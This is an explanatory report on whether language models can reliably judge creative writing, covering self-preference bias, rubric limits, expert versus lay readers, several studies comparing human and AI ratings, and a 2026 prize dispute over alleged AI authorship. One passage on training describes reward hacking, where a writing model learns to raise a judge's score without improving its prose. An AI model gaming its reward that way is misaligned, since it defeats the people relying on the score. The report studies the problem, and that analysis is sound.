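# Can AI judge the quality of its own creative writing?

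## What does it mean for an AI to judge its own writing?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write stories, poems and screenplays. They can also grade or critique a story. This second role is common and is called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, describes it as using a capable model to evaluate the outputs of other models or its own. An AI judge is a language model asked to score a text or choose the better of two.

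Using a model to judge stories is appealing because it is faster than human readers and cheaper than professional ones. A model can grade thousands of stories in the time an editor needs for a few. But a program can't check a story the way it can check a sum or run a piece of code, because two quite different stories can both succeed as answers to the same prompt.

### How a language model writes

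A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, picks one and adds it to the text. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece across an enormous body of writing. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any document in almost any manner.

Further training, known as post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. The model first learns to imitate example answers. Developers then train it to give the kind of answer that people or other models preferred. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, something scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

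These training stages change the fiction a model writes. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares how human authors and four successive versions of one open model, OLMo 32B, continued the openings of published stories. In stories from *The New Yorker*, about 20% of the human sentences expressed conflict, compared with 47% of the base model's and 7.5% of the fully trained model's. Emotionally neutral sentences rose from 13% in the base model to 45% in the fully trained one, against 29% in the human text. Variation in style from story to story also fell, from about six times the human level to about half of it.

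Li and colleagues measured variation. They make no claim about quality and did not ask readers whether the less varied stories were worse. Still, a fully trained assistant evidently has its own style. When a developer uses the same assistant as a judge, the judge has had the same training as the writer, which is one reason to doubt that it would count that style as a fault.

### Three uses of an AI judge

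The most familiar use is grading a finished text. When a novelist pastes a chapter into a chatbot and asks how good it is, the chatbot is an informal judge. Researchers do the same with fixed instructions. In *Writing-RL* (2025), a project on training models to write long texts, the judge is instructed to score a text from 0 to 20 on several criteria, reserve 20 for a masterpiece, and be critical of "any failings or amateurish elements".

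A judge can also choose among drafts. In best-of-N selection, the writing model produces N versions of a story and the developer keeps the one the judge ranks highest. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), which presents a collection of story pairs for testing judges, used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to generate 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. The paper's own scoring model ranked the stories, and human readers then compared the model's top and bottom choices.

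The most far-reaching use is in training, where the judge's score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, so the writer learns to produce more of whatever the judge scores highly. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) applies this to short stories of about 1,000 words. Sometimes the same model is both writer and judge. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model with what its announcement calls a self-judging mechanism, in which the model "acts as its own critic" on tasks with no checkable answer and gives feedback based on written criteria.

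A judge's mistakes do more harm in training than in grading. A wrong grade misleads one author about one chapter. During training, wrong rewards change the writing model itself and can teach it to raise the judge's score without improving its prose, a problem called reward hacking.

### Own text, other models' text, human text

An AI model may judge text that it wrote, text that another model wrote, or text by a person, and each case calls for different evidence. A model judging its own writing normally receives only the text, with no record of having produced it, so "own" refers only to where the text came from. Some studies count text as a model's own only if the identical model wrote it, while others include text by related models from the same company.

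If a model gives its own story a generous grade, it may favour its own work, or it may be generous to anything in a machine's style, or to everything it reads. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs other judges and other texts for comparison.

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own model's text higher than other readers do. The *own-model premium* is the part of self-preference that other AI judges don't share. In a hypothetical example, human readers choose model A's stories over a rival's in 50 of 100 pairs, a panel of unrelated AI judges chooses them in 62, and model A chooses them in 70. Model A's self-preference is 20 points. The unrelated AI judges share 12 of those points, and the remaining 8 are the own-model premium. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, calculates this premium using six control judges.

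A model that seems to favour its own writing may favour machine-written text in general. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) separates these two preferences by reanalysing an experiment by Laurito and colleagues. In the experiment, five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, chose between human-written and machine-written descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. For products, every model chose the machine-written text more often than human judges did, by 26 to 59 percentage points. Across all the material, the additional preference for a model's own text averaged about 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The models are old and the experiment did not test stories, so the result may not hold for creative writing by newer models.

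Some models overrate their own text when they judge it, while others underrate it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) measured 20 models and found that eight favoured their own text, nine marked it down, and three showed no measurable bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own text down the most. An average near zero across models can therefore hide biases in both directions.

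AI judges disagree widely even about human text, where their errors can't come from judging their own writing or a related model's. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had a panel of AI judges mark student essays that trained people had already marked. On the same essays, the two human raters differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale, while the harshest and most lenient AI judges differed by 15% to 33%. A grade from a single model therefore depends heavily on which model gave it.

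### The basic measures

A *pointwise score* is a grade for one text on its own, such as 8 out of 10. In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge reads two texts and says which is better.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) sets out the drawbacks of comparing texts in pairs and of grading them separately. Comparisons agree better with people's judgments because the judge can measure each text against the other. However, AI judges often favour the text in a particular position, so careful researchers run every pair in both orders. A judge may also place story A above B, B above C and C above A, in which case no shortcut gives a dependable ordering and the researcher has to compare every pair. For 64 drafts, that means 2,016 pairs, or 4,032 comparisons in both orders, while grading them separately takes 64 grades.

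*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in which a judge picks the text that people preferred. Guessing gives 50%. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 526 pairs of creative texts in Chinese and English. GPT-5.2 reached 53%, and Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, reached 64% when it reasoned before answering. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 73% on the Reddit stories of Fein and colleagues, but this does not show that it was the better critic, because pairwise accuracy depends on whose preferences count as correct. Fein and colleagues used readers' votes, while the creative pairs used by Chen and colleagues came from a different collection with different preference labels.

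*Correlation* with human ratings measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfectly in step). Adding three points to every grade a judge gives leaves the correlation unchanged, so it can't reveal that the judge is too generous overall. A judge can also correlate fairly well with reference ratings and still be poor at choosing among drafts. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 general chatbot prompts, and its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings. Keeping the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over a random pick that a perfect choice would have achieved.

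Most of the agreement in that experiment was about which prompts drew good answers overall, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27, and about two thirds of the pairs received identical scores. Landesberg illustrates the effect of ties with four drafts whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same top score, the choice is left to chance, and the expected quality of the chosen draft is about 0.74 rather than 0.90.

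A *rubric* is a written list of criteria that a judge uses to grade a text. With some rubrics, such as the one in the *Writing-RL* prompt, the judge gives a score on each criterion. Others consist of yes/no tests. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), for example, has a model draft questions that begin "Does the response..." and each test exactly one thing.

A *reward model* is a model trained on human preferences to score texts, often so that its scores can guide the training of a writing model. Fein and colleagues trained one on 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories to give the higher score to the story with more votes. Because this training uses only the difference between the two scores in a pair, the scores have no natural zero or built-in pass mark.

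### Ranking and grading

In an invented example, experts and two AI judges grade the same three drafts of a story out of 10, and an editor accepts nothing below 7.

| Draft | Experts | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8.0 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 8.1 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 8.3 | 3 |

Judge 1 orders all three pairs as the experts do, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%, and its correlation with their grades is 0.996. In best-of-N selection it would correctly keep draft C. But it is useless as a grader, because it overrates the drafts by about 4.5 points on average and passes all of them, when the experts would reject them all.

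Judge 2 has the opposite problem. It orders one of the three pairs of drafts correctly and would keep draft A, the worst of the three. But it scores all three below 7, so an editor who relied on it would correctly send them all back.

Judge 1's scores are good enough for some uses. Reinforcement learning, for example, often depends on a draft's *advantage*, meaning how far its score is above or below its group's average. Judge 1 puts drafts A and B below the average and C above it, as the experts do. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* uses a weaker model to stand in for an expert grader, and its instructions require the two to agree on advantage "rather than absolute reward".

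*RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes in its survey of judging methods that rubric-based grading and educational feedback call for calibrated absolute judgments, in which an 8 means what a competent reader would mean by an 8.

Judge 1's closely spaced grades exaggerate a pattern that researchers have measured. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, asked 12 open models to grade answers to general prompts, each answer on its own. On a ten-point scale, the better answers often scored above 8, but Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, a model built for judging, also gave the worse answers an average between 7 and 8. Because the models graded in whole numbers, they could not record small differences, and Qwen2.5 70B tied about 44% of the pairs. Judge 1's grades would all round to 8, which would erase its perfect ranking. Even the most consistent models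 repeated their most frequent grade only 70% to 80% of the time, so a gap of a tenth of a point would be unreliable even with decimals.

Subtracting a judge's average error from its scores doesn't correct them if the judge scores weak and strong drafts too much alike. Judge 1 scores 4.5 points too high on average, and subtracting 4.5 gives 3.5, 3.6 and 3.8 where the experts gave 2, 3 and 6. This still overrates the worst draft and now badly underrates the best. *LLM Judges as Raters* found the same problem in essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, where the AI judges marked the weakest fifth 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. The pattern appeared clearly in only two of four further essay sets, and it reversed in a set of long narrative essays, the closest of them to fiction. Setting a pass mark therefore requires expert grades on the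 kind of writing being judged.

Choosing among drafts requires only a ranking, so it avoids these problems as long as one of the drafts is worth keeping. In the example, the best draft is a 6, and a judge that can only rank will still choose it. An editor reading submissions has to find the best one and also know when to reject them all. We therefore have to ask separately whether a model can tell which of its own drafts are better and whether it can tell when none is good enough.

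## Is there a standard of good writing to judge by?

Both questions assume that one draft can be better than another and that calling a draft "good enough" means more than that one reader likes it. If taste in fiction were purely personal, an AI judge that gave a dull story 9 out of 10 would not be making a mistake. Anyone who calls the grade wrong needs a human judgment to compare it with and a reason to trust that judgment.

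### Agreement among experts

Psychologists who study creativity faced this problem long before language models existed. In 1982 Teresa Amabile set aside the search for a definition of creativity and proposed the Consensual Assessment Technique, which counts a piece of work as creative to the extent that suitable observers, working independently, agree that it is.

The observers must know the field, so poets or poetry editors would rate poems. Each one works alone, sees the pieces in a different random order and gets no criteria from the researcher. They rate the pieces relative to one another, and they rate technical quality separately so that the researcher can check whether they are treating it as the same thing as creativity. If the experts rank the poems similarly without conferring, they are probably responding to something in the poems.

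In early studies, every participant made the same kind of thing, such as a collage from identical materials. John Baer, James Kaufman and Claudia Gentile (2004), in *Extension of the Consensual Assessment Technique to Nonparallel Creative Products*, tested whether judges would still agree when writers had worked from different prompts. Thirteen experts rated about a hundred each of stories, poems and personal narratives by American eighth-graders, and their ratings were still highly reliable.

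A panel can be reliable even when its members agree only moderately, because individual quirks cancel out when ratings are averaged. If the ratings of any two judges correlate at r, the average of k judges has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). If r is 0.4, the average of three experts has a reliability of 0.67, and the average of thirteen has 0.90. The technique therefore gives much better grounds for trusting a panel than for trusting any one expert.

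It also produces only a ranking. Schoolchildren's stories vary widely in quality, so they are easier to rank than several competent drafts of the same scene.

### Genre and culture

Members of a group may agree about a story's quality because they learned the same tastes. Readers of detective fiction want the clues hidden and then fairly explained, but readers of literary short stories may find that kind of plot contrived. Two panels could therefore rank the same ten stories in opposite orders, even if the members of each panel closely agreed with one another.

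Culture raises the same difficulty. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) discusses the charge that a story can be a "postcolonial formula". To make that charge fairly, a critic has to know the tradition well enough to tell a convention from a cliché. An outsider may mistake a common image for an original one, or a local phrase for an error.

There can still be standards even if both objections are right. People who read a lot of detective stories, for example, will often agree that a particular one is bad as a detective story. But an "expert" has to be an expert in the kind of writing being judged.

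### Expert readers and lay readers

A harder objection is that professional writers and ordinary readers may want different things. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) measured the difference in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* They asked 28 writers, nearly all of them students or graduates of leading American writing programmes, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Alice Munro, Han Kang and David Foster Wallace. Three writers imitated each author. For each passage of 200 to 450 words, the writer received 20 extracts from the author's work, a description of the style and a summary of what to write. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each produced 50 passages from the same instructions.

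The 28 writers then served as expert readers, alongside 131 college-educated lay readers, but never judged their own work. Readers compared a human passage with an AI passage on the same content and chose the better written. They didn't know which was which, because authorship labels can affect readers. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original and chose the closer imitation. Three experts and five lay readers judged each pair, and the majority decided.

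For a second round, the researchers bought the books of 30 living authors and fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books. They cut the books into passages, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained the copy to write the passage from the summary. They left the passage that the model would later imitate out of the training data.

The table shows how often the majority chose the AI passage.

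| Question and AI text | Expert readers | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written: prompted AI | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| Better written: fine-tuned AI | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Closer to the author: prompted AI | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| Closer to the author: fine-tuned AI | 81.1% | 80.0% |

With prompted text, the two groups disagreed sharply about quality. After fine-tuning, both preferred the machine.

Majority votes make a preference look stronger than it is in individual readers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) analyses the individual votes. Its odds ratios imply that experts judging quality chose the AI passage about 27% of the time when the AI was prompted and 58% after it was fine-tuned. Among lay readers, the share rose from about 57% to 70%. This appears to be the same experiment with a larger lay group of 516 people, since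 the number of experts, the number of pairs and the experts' agreement scores all match. It therefore strengthens the finding about lay readers but does not independently test the finding about experts.

The experts also agreed with one another more than the lay readers did. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when readers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On writing quality, the experts' kappa was 0.41 for the prompted passages and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones. For the 516 lay readers, it was 0.08 and 0.12. If choices split about evenly between two passages, a kappa of 0.08 means that two readers pick the same one 54% of the time. A large sample of lay readers can therefore show which passage most readers will prefer, but it barely helps predict what any one reader will choose.

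The readers' written reasons help explain the split. Lay readers praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long", although Wallace is known for long sentences. Experts wrote more, quoted particular lines more often, and discussed the narrator's point of view and whether an image supported the theme. But easy reading could sway experts too. One writer, on learning that a preferred passage came from a machine, admitted to having looked "primarily for just readability".

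The experts reversed their preference, but their agreement suggests that they did have a standard, because it was higher in the round in which they favoured the machine. Fine-tuning had also changed the prose. Before it, the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between a passage's score on an AI detector and the experts' dislike of it. Afterwards that effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The experts seem to have been responding to faults in the prompted text, and to have stopped objecting once fine-tuning removed many of them.

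The result doesn't extend to whole stories. The researchers supplied the content, so nobody had to invent a plot or build to a convincing ending. The human writers were imitating someone else's voice, and the test of fine-tuned models used only 30 AI passages, each compared with three human ones. All the experts lived in the United States, and the lay readers were born there or in Britain.

### How much of taste can be put into words?

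Experts may agree that one story is better and still struggle to say why. This matters for AI judges because a rubric can include only what someone can put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much a rubric leaves out. They collected 317 million human judgments on 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including fiction, humour, law and mathematics. The judgments came from real decisions, such as upvotes, magazine selections and prizes.

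Their scheme divides the preferences that people share into three parts. The *verifiable* part is what an ordinary computer program can check, such as how a story is split into paragraphs. The *articulable* part is what can be put into words as a criterion for a language model to apply, such as whether "micro-tension keeps pages turning". The *tacit* part is whatever else about these preferences can be predicted from the text. The scheme leaves out purely personal preference and noise.

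To estimate the sizes, Spangher and colleagues built three predictors for each kind of decision. The first used only programs, and the second added criteria written in words. For the third, they trained the language model Llama 3.1 8B on the texts, the criterion scores and the human decisions. The difference in performance between the second and third predictors is the *articulability gap*.

One test used upvotes on stories in Reddit's WritingPrompts forum. A predictor's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen preferred story above a randomly chosen other one, so guessing scores 0.5. The programs and stated criteria scored 0.665, and the trained model scored 0.792. The programs and criteria therefore achieved about 57% of the trained model's improvement over guessing (0.165 out of 0.292).

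For creative writing as a whole, the gap was between 34% and 39%, among the largest of the seven fields. In coding, mathematics, journalism and law, at least 85% of the predictable preference could be put into words. Programs alone explained from 13% to 80%, depending on the field.

Adding criteria narrowed the gap with the trained model but didn't close it. On the Reddit stories, the researchers increased the number of criteria from 8 to 144, which raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimated that searching indefinitely would raise it only to about 0.668. Better wording and stronger judges didn't close the gap either. When the researchers tried to remove signals unrelated to quality, such as the time of posting, the trained model's score fell, but a gap remained.

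For a prompt about a necromancer, for example, the criteria-based model's favourite was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, with strong escalation and payoff. The trained model's favourite was a first-person account with no dialogue that scored high on voice. Each model ranked the other's favourite about tenth out of 22. No people judged these stories, so the example doesn't show which choice was better. But among stories that readers had voted on, when the two models picked different ones for the same prompt, the readers' favourite was the trained model's pick 1.5 times as often as it was the criteria-based model's.

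Surprisingly, expert selections were easier to put into words than crowd votes. On best-of lists of stories, Spangher and colleagues found no articulability gap, meaning that a trained model could not predict the editors' choices from the text any better than a rubric could. A rubric may still miss some of what an editor sees, since the model was fairly small and expert selections were often the hardest to predict. Where a gap does appear, the researchers don't claim to have shown that it is tacit knowledge, only that several other explanations fail to account for it.

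### The dispute over "The Serpent in the Grove"

Human judgment can also fail in public, as it did in the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, received 7,806 entries. "The Serpent in the Grove", by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, won the prize for the Caribbean region, and the literary magazine *Granta* published it in May with the other regional winners.

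Readers soon accused Nazir of using AI, and much of the argument was about the prose. KBC's *Commonwealth-winning short story faces allegations of being written by AI* reports both the regional judge's praise for "sublime" and "precise" language and readers' complaints about lines such as "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink". In a New Statesman essay, the person whose post on X began the dispute pointed to repeated "not X but Y" constructions and to similes that stop making sense on inspection, and called the story "not particularly good".

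Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, then classified Nazir's story as 100% AI-generated. It also flagged two of the other four regional winners, one of them only in part. According to Sakal's *AI Writing Controversy*, two other detectors, GPTZero and QuillBot, classified Nazir's story as human. *Granta*'s publisher gave the story to Claude, which replied that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Claude is a general chatbot, and its error rate on such questions is unknown.

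Accounts of Pangram's results for earlier years also conflict. The Indian Express reported in *Jamir Nazir's AI-suspected story 'The Serpent in the Grove'* (2026) that Pangram had found nothing suspicious among previous winners, but the New Statesman essay says Pangram flagged two from 2025.

Pangram's results elsewhere support only limited conclusions. In the imitation experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that it flagged 97% of the prompted AI passages and none of the human ones. But the human passages came from writers at American programmes, so the experiment doesn't show how often Pangram would wrongly flag writers like Nazir, a Trinidadian author who told *The Observer* that he dictates his stories to a phone. Pangram also flagged only 3% of the passages from fine-tuned models, so a passage it doesn't flag could still be AI-written.

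The foundation interviewed the regional winners and examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, but ran no detector. Farook (2026), the foundation's Director-General, announced on 22 June in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that it was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". The statement lists the kinds of evidence but does not describe what was in any draft, so outsiders must take the finding on trust. Nazir won the overall prize on 30 June. *Granta* ended its partnership with the foundation, which later delayed opening the 2027 competition to review its rules, as The Indian Express reported in *AI scandal fallout* (2026).

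The public evidence therefore doesn't show that a machine fooled the judges, but it does show that some experienced readers were mistaken. If the inquiry was right, people who felt certain they could recognise a machine's prose misjudged a human author. If it was wrong, at least seven readers and judges passed an AI story through several rounds, and the inquiry also failed to detect it. The disagreement about quality remains either way, because knowing who wrote the sunrise simile doesn't settle whether it works.

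A second prize faced a similar dispute later in the year. Pangram flagged almost all of "The Blue Fighter", by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, as AI-generated after it had won the Caine Prize for African Writing. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reported that investigators studied his drafts and timestamps, established that he had worked on the story for 27 hours, and let the award stand. *The Atlantic*, which had raised the suspicion, replied that Pangram had classified all 25 previous winners as human.

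### Choosing a yardstick

For the craft of literary prose, the fairest standard is the judgment of at least three expert readers, and preferably more, who know the genre and tradition, work independently and don't know who wrote each piece. An AI judge shouldn't have to agree with the panel more closely than its members agree with one another. With a kappa of 0.41 between experts, a judge that disagrees with one expert may agree with another.

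The standard for popularity is the judgment of a large sample of the intended audience, such as the Reddit votes in Fein and colleagues' collection. Predicting those votes well doesn't make a judge a good literary editor. The imitation experiment shows how far popular and expert taste can diverge on ordinary prompted AI prose, which is what a chatbot normally produces when asked for a story.

Rankings and choices between pairs are not enough to set a pass mark. The best guide is the decisions of editors or script readers who were free to reject every submission. Those decisions also reflect budgets and what the publisher bought last month, so the editors or script readers should grade the writing separately.

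Drafts and timestamps are the right evidence for deciding who wrote a text. A judge's ability to recognize good prose can't replace them, and neither can a detector's score, though a score can be a reason to ask for the drafts.

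## How highly do models rate AI-written stories?

Several research groups have asked both human readers and AI judges to grade the same stories, some written by people and some by language models. When neither the readers nor the AI judges know who wrote each story, a gap between their grades shows how differently they respond to the text itself.

### Grades on eleven dimensions

The most detailed recent comparison is *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026). It used 100 human stories chosen at random from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 3) each wrote 20 stories of 200 to 500 words from other prompts in the same forum.

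The human readers were 115 volunteers, including academics, students and people outside universities. They contributed 441 evaluations, a little over two per story. The only AI judge was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that had written none of the stories. Neither the readers nor the judge saw who wrote each story, and both graded each story from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions. The judge graded each dimension in a separate conversation because, in a trial, its grades were too similar when it gave all 11 at once.

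The table shows the average grades on eight of the dimensions.

| Dimension | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | AI judge: human stories | AI judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity (overall) | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
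| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

The readers rated the two sets of stories similarly. The only statistically significant differences were in elaboration (richness of detail) and authenticity (the sense of a genuine personal voice), and both favoured the AI stories. The AI judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 dimensions.

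Averaged over the 11 dimensions, the readers rated the AI stories 0.14 points higher than the human ones, while the judge rated them 0.40 points higher. The judge scored the human stories about 1.3 points higher than the readers did, and the AI stories about 1.6 points higher. Most of its overrating therefore applied to both kinds of story, with roughly a quarter of a point extra for the AI ones. Its true preference for AI stories may be stronger, because it already gave the human stories 4.9 for creativity, which left almost no room to score the AI stories higher.

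The judge's instructions may partly explain its generous scores. The study's scale ran from "poor" to "excellent", but the instructions defined a 5 as "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence for the aspect". A competent story can contain clear evidence of imagination without being excellent. But the same wording applied to both sets of stories, so it can't easily explain why the AI stories gained more.

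Tutone and colleagues call the preference a self-preference bias. But Llama was judging other models' stories, so in this report's terms it is a preference for machine-written text.

### Why a score that never varies is useless

The judge gave all 100 AI stories a 5 on six dimensions, including creativity, originality and value. The readers' creativity grades varied, with a standard error of 0.09. For 100 stories, that implies a typical story was about 0.9 points above or below the average, though some of this spread comes from disagreement between readers.

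A score can identify weak work only if weak work tends to score lower. The judge gave every AI story a 5, the highest possible grade, so an editor who wanted to reject the 20 least creative stories couldn't use its grades to choose them. The readers' grades would give the editor a place to start.

When a judge gives every draft the same score, best-of-N selection also becomes a random draw. In reinforcement learning, every draft's advantage is zero, so comparing the drafts provides no training signal for the writing model.

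The judge's grades for the human stories did vary, but they matched the readers' ranking only weakly. Tutone and colleagues measured the match with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Each story had only about two readers, so the human averages are noisy, which would lower tau even for a good judge. But the same readers graded every dimension, so noise alone is unlikely to explain why the judge did so much better on elaboration than on surprise.

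### Sixty people and sixty models

An earlier study, *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024), separated readers by training and found that it mattered a great deal. The study compared stories by 60 people and 60 models, ranging from small open models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each person and model wrote a story of up to five sentences for each of four sets of words, such as "petrol, diesel, pump", and was told to avoid the obvious storyline. The researchers kept 431 stories after dropping those of unsuitable length and those by one participant who had ignored the instructions.

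Three groups graded the stories from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written each one. The experts were two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience. Ninety-six lay readers graded 273 of the stories, with five readers per story. The AI judges were versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.

| Who graded | Creativity of human stories | Creativity of AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
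| Lay readers | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| AI judges | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The experts rated the human stories 1.25 points higher than the AI stories, but the AI judges rated the AI stories 1.85 points higher. On surprise, the experts gave the human stories 3.20 and the AI stories 1.68, while the AI judges gave the human stories 2.01 and the AI stories 3.74.

These judges graded the human stories almost exactly as the lay readers did, but they graded the AI stories about 0.6 points higher than the lay readers did. Llama, by contrast, graded everything generously in the August 2026 study.

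The experts' favourite human and AI stories for "petrol, diesel, pump" illustrate the difference in style. In the human story, the narrator meets the actor Vin Diesel at a gym, learns how to "get my pump on", and asks whether he has any siblings named after petrol. The AI story describes a rusted fuel pump in an overgrown field, "a silent sentinel to a bygone era", with sunflowers around its base and a robin nesting in the nozzle. The human story uses the words in unexpected ways, while the AI story mostly describes a pump that once dispensed petrol and diesel.

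The three AI judges also agreed with one another more closely than the two experts did. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 across the qualities they graded, compared with 0.62 to 0.90 for the experts. A researcher who checked only agreement would have found the AI judges more reliable than the experts, but judges can agree because they share an error, and averaging their scores doesn't remove it.

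The human grades have weaknesses too. The two psychology students were not professional writers or editors, and five-sentence stories leave little room for plot or character. The experts also guessed correctly 94% of the time whether a person or a machine wrote a story, so they may have marked some stories down because they recognised them as AI-written. But recognising AI writing doesn't by itself make readers dislike it, since the lay readers guessed correctly 81% of the time and still gave the AI stories much higher grades.

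### A Nobel laureate's paragraph

The human authors in these studies were amateurs. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) claim in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish* that models prefer their own writing even to that of Nobel Prize winners. They illustrate this with a single comparison, between a paragraph by the 2022 laureate Annie Ernaux and a model's version of the same scene. Ernaux's paragraph recalls a dinner in a smart restaurant in Tours where the staff treated the narrator's party with contempt. The model's narrator describes "the precise moment when social class became visible to me".

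The model preferred its own paragraph, which it called more streamlined and more impactful, and described Ernaux's as literal and fragmented. This single example doesn't show how often models make such judgments, and the paper doesn't name the model. Ernaux's Nobel Prize also doesn't prove that her paragraph is better than the model's imitation.

The same paper includes a larger test of this kind, which pairs 280 paragraphs from *New Yorker* flash fiction by acclaimed authors with imitations by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As a judge, GPT-4o chose the human paragraph only 7.5% of the time. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before answering, chose it 67.7% of the time. No human readers compared these pairs, and the researchers assumed that the published author's paragraph was better. That is probably true of most pairs, since expert readers in the imitation experiment usually preferred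 human passages to prompted AI ones, but it won't be true of all.

### What the first studies found

The Torrance Tests for Creative Writing, published in 2024, were an early attempt to judge stories more exactly. They adapt a psychological test of creative thinking into 14 yes/no questions about a story, grouped under fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. The study used 48 stories of roughly 1,500 to 2,500 words. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote the other 36 from the same premises.

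Experts found that the AI stories passed fewer tests than the human ones. Researchers then asked models to apply the same tests. According to *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of the field, these models were ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. Their verdicts had no positive correlation with the experts', and *Fabula* (2026), a paper about an AI tool for writers, concludes that models of late 2023 could not evaluate writing with such tests.

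A second study from 2024, *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories* by Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, had more hopeful results. It used 1,056 short stories by people and by older programs such as GPT-2, which human raters had already graded on six criteria. Four models then graded the stories from 1 to 5. Grades from the best-performing model, a small open model called Beluga-13B, had a correlation of only 0.25 with the human ratings for individual stories. When the researchers averaged the grades for each program's stories and ranked the programs, the correlation rose to 0.70, nearly as high as the 0.73 for an individual human rater.

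Because of that result, Chhun and colleagues used Beluga-13B and a second model to grade stories by newer models, with no human graders. Beluga gave the human stories an average of 3.42, its own stories 3.84 and the larger Llama-30B's stories 4.08. The researchers concluded that models wrote short stories at least as well as the human authors.

Beluga's high correlation may not hold for newer programs, because it came largely from older programs that wrote plainly worse stories than humans did. Beluga gave GPT-2's stories 2.63 and those of another early program 1.49. A judge that can rank an incoherent story below a coherent one may still be unable to compare a human story with a fluent AI-written one. The low grades do show that AI judges don't favour a text merely because a machine produced it, and that at least some of them mark down machine writing when its faults are obvious.

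Newer models rarely write the incoherent stories that made GPT-2 easy to mark down, and expert readers preferred the fine-tuned models' writing in the imitation experiment. Some judges have also improved. On pairs drawn from the 48 stories of the Torrance study, Chakrabarty and colleagues report that GPT-4o agreed with the experts' preferences 56% of the time and o3 85%. Part of o3's success may come from familiarity with the human stories, which had appeared in a famous magazine, and the AI stories came from models that now look dated. Even so, later models can evidently judge better than those of 2023 did.

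### Could the AI stories really be better?

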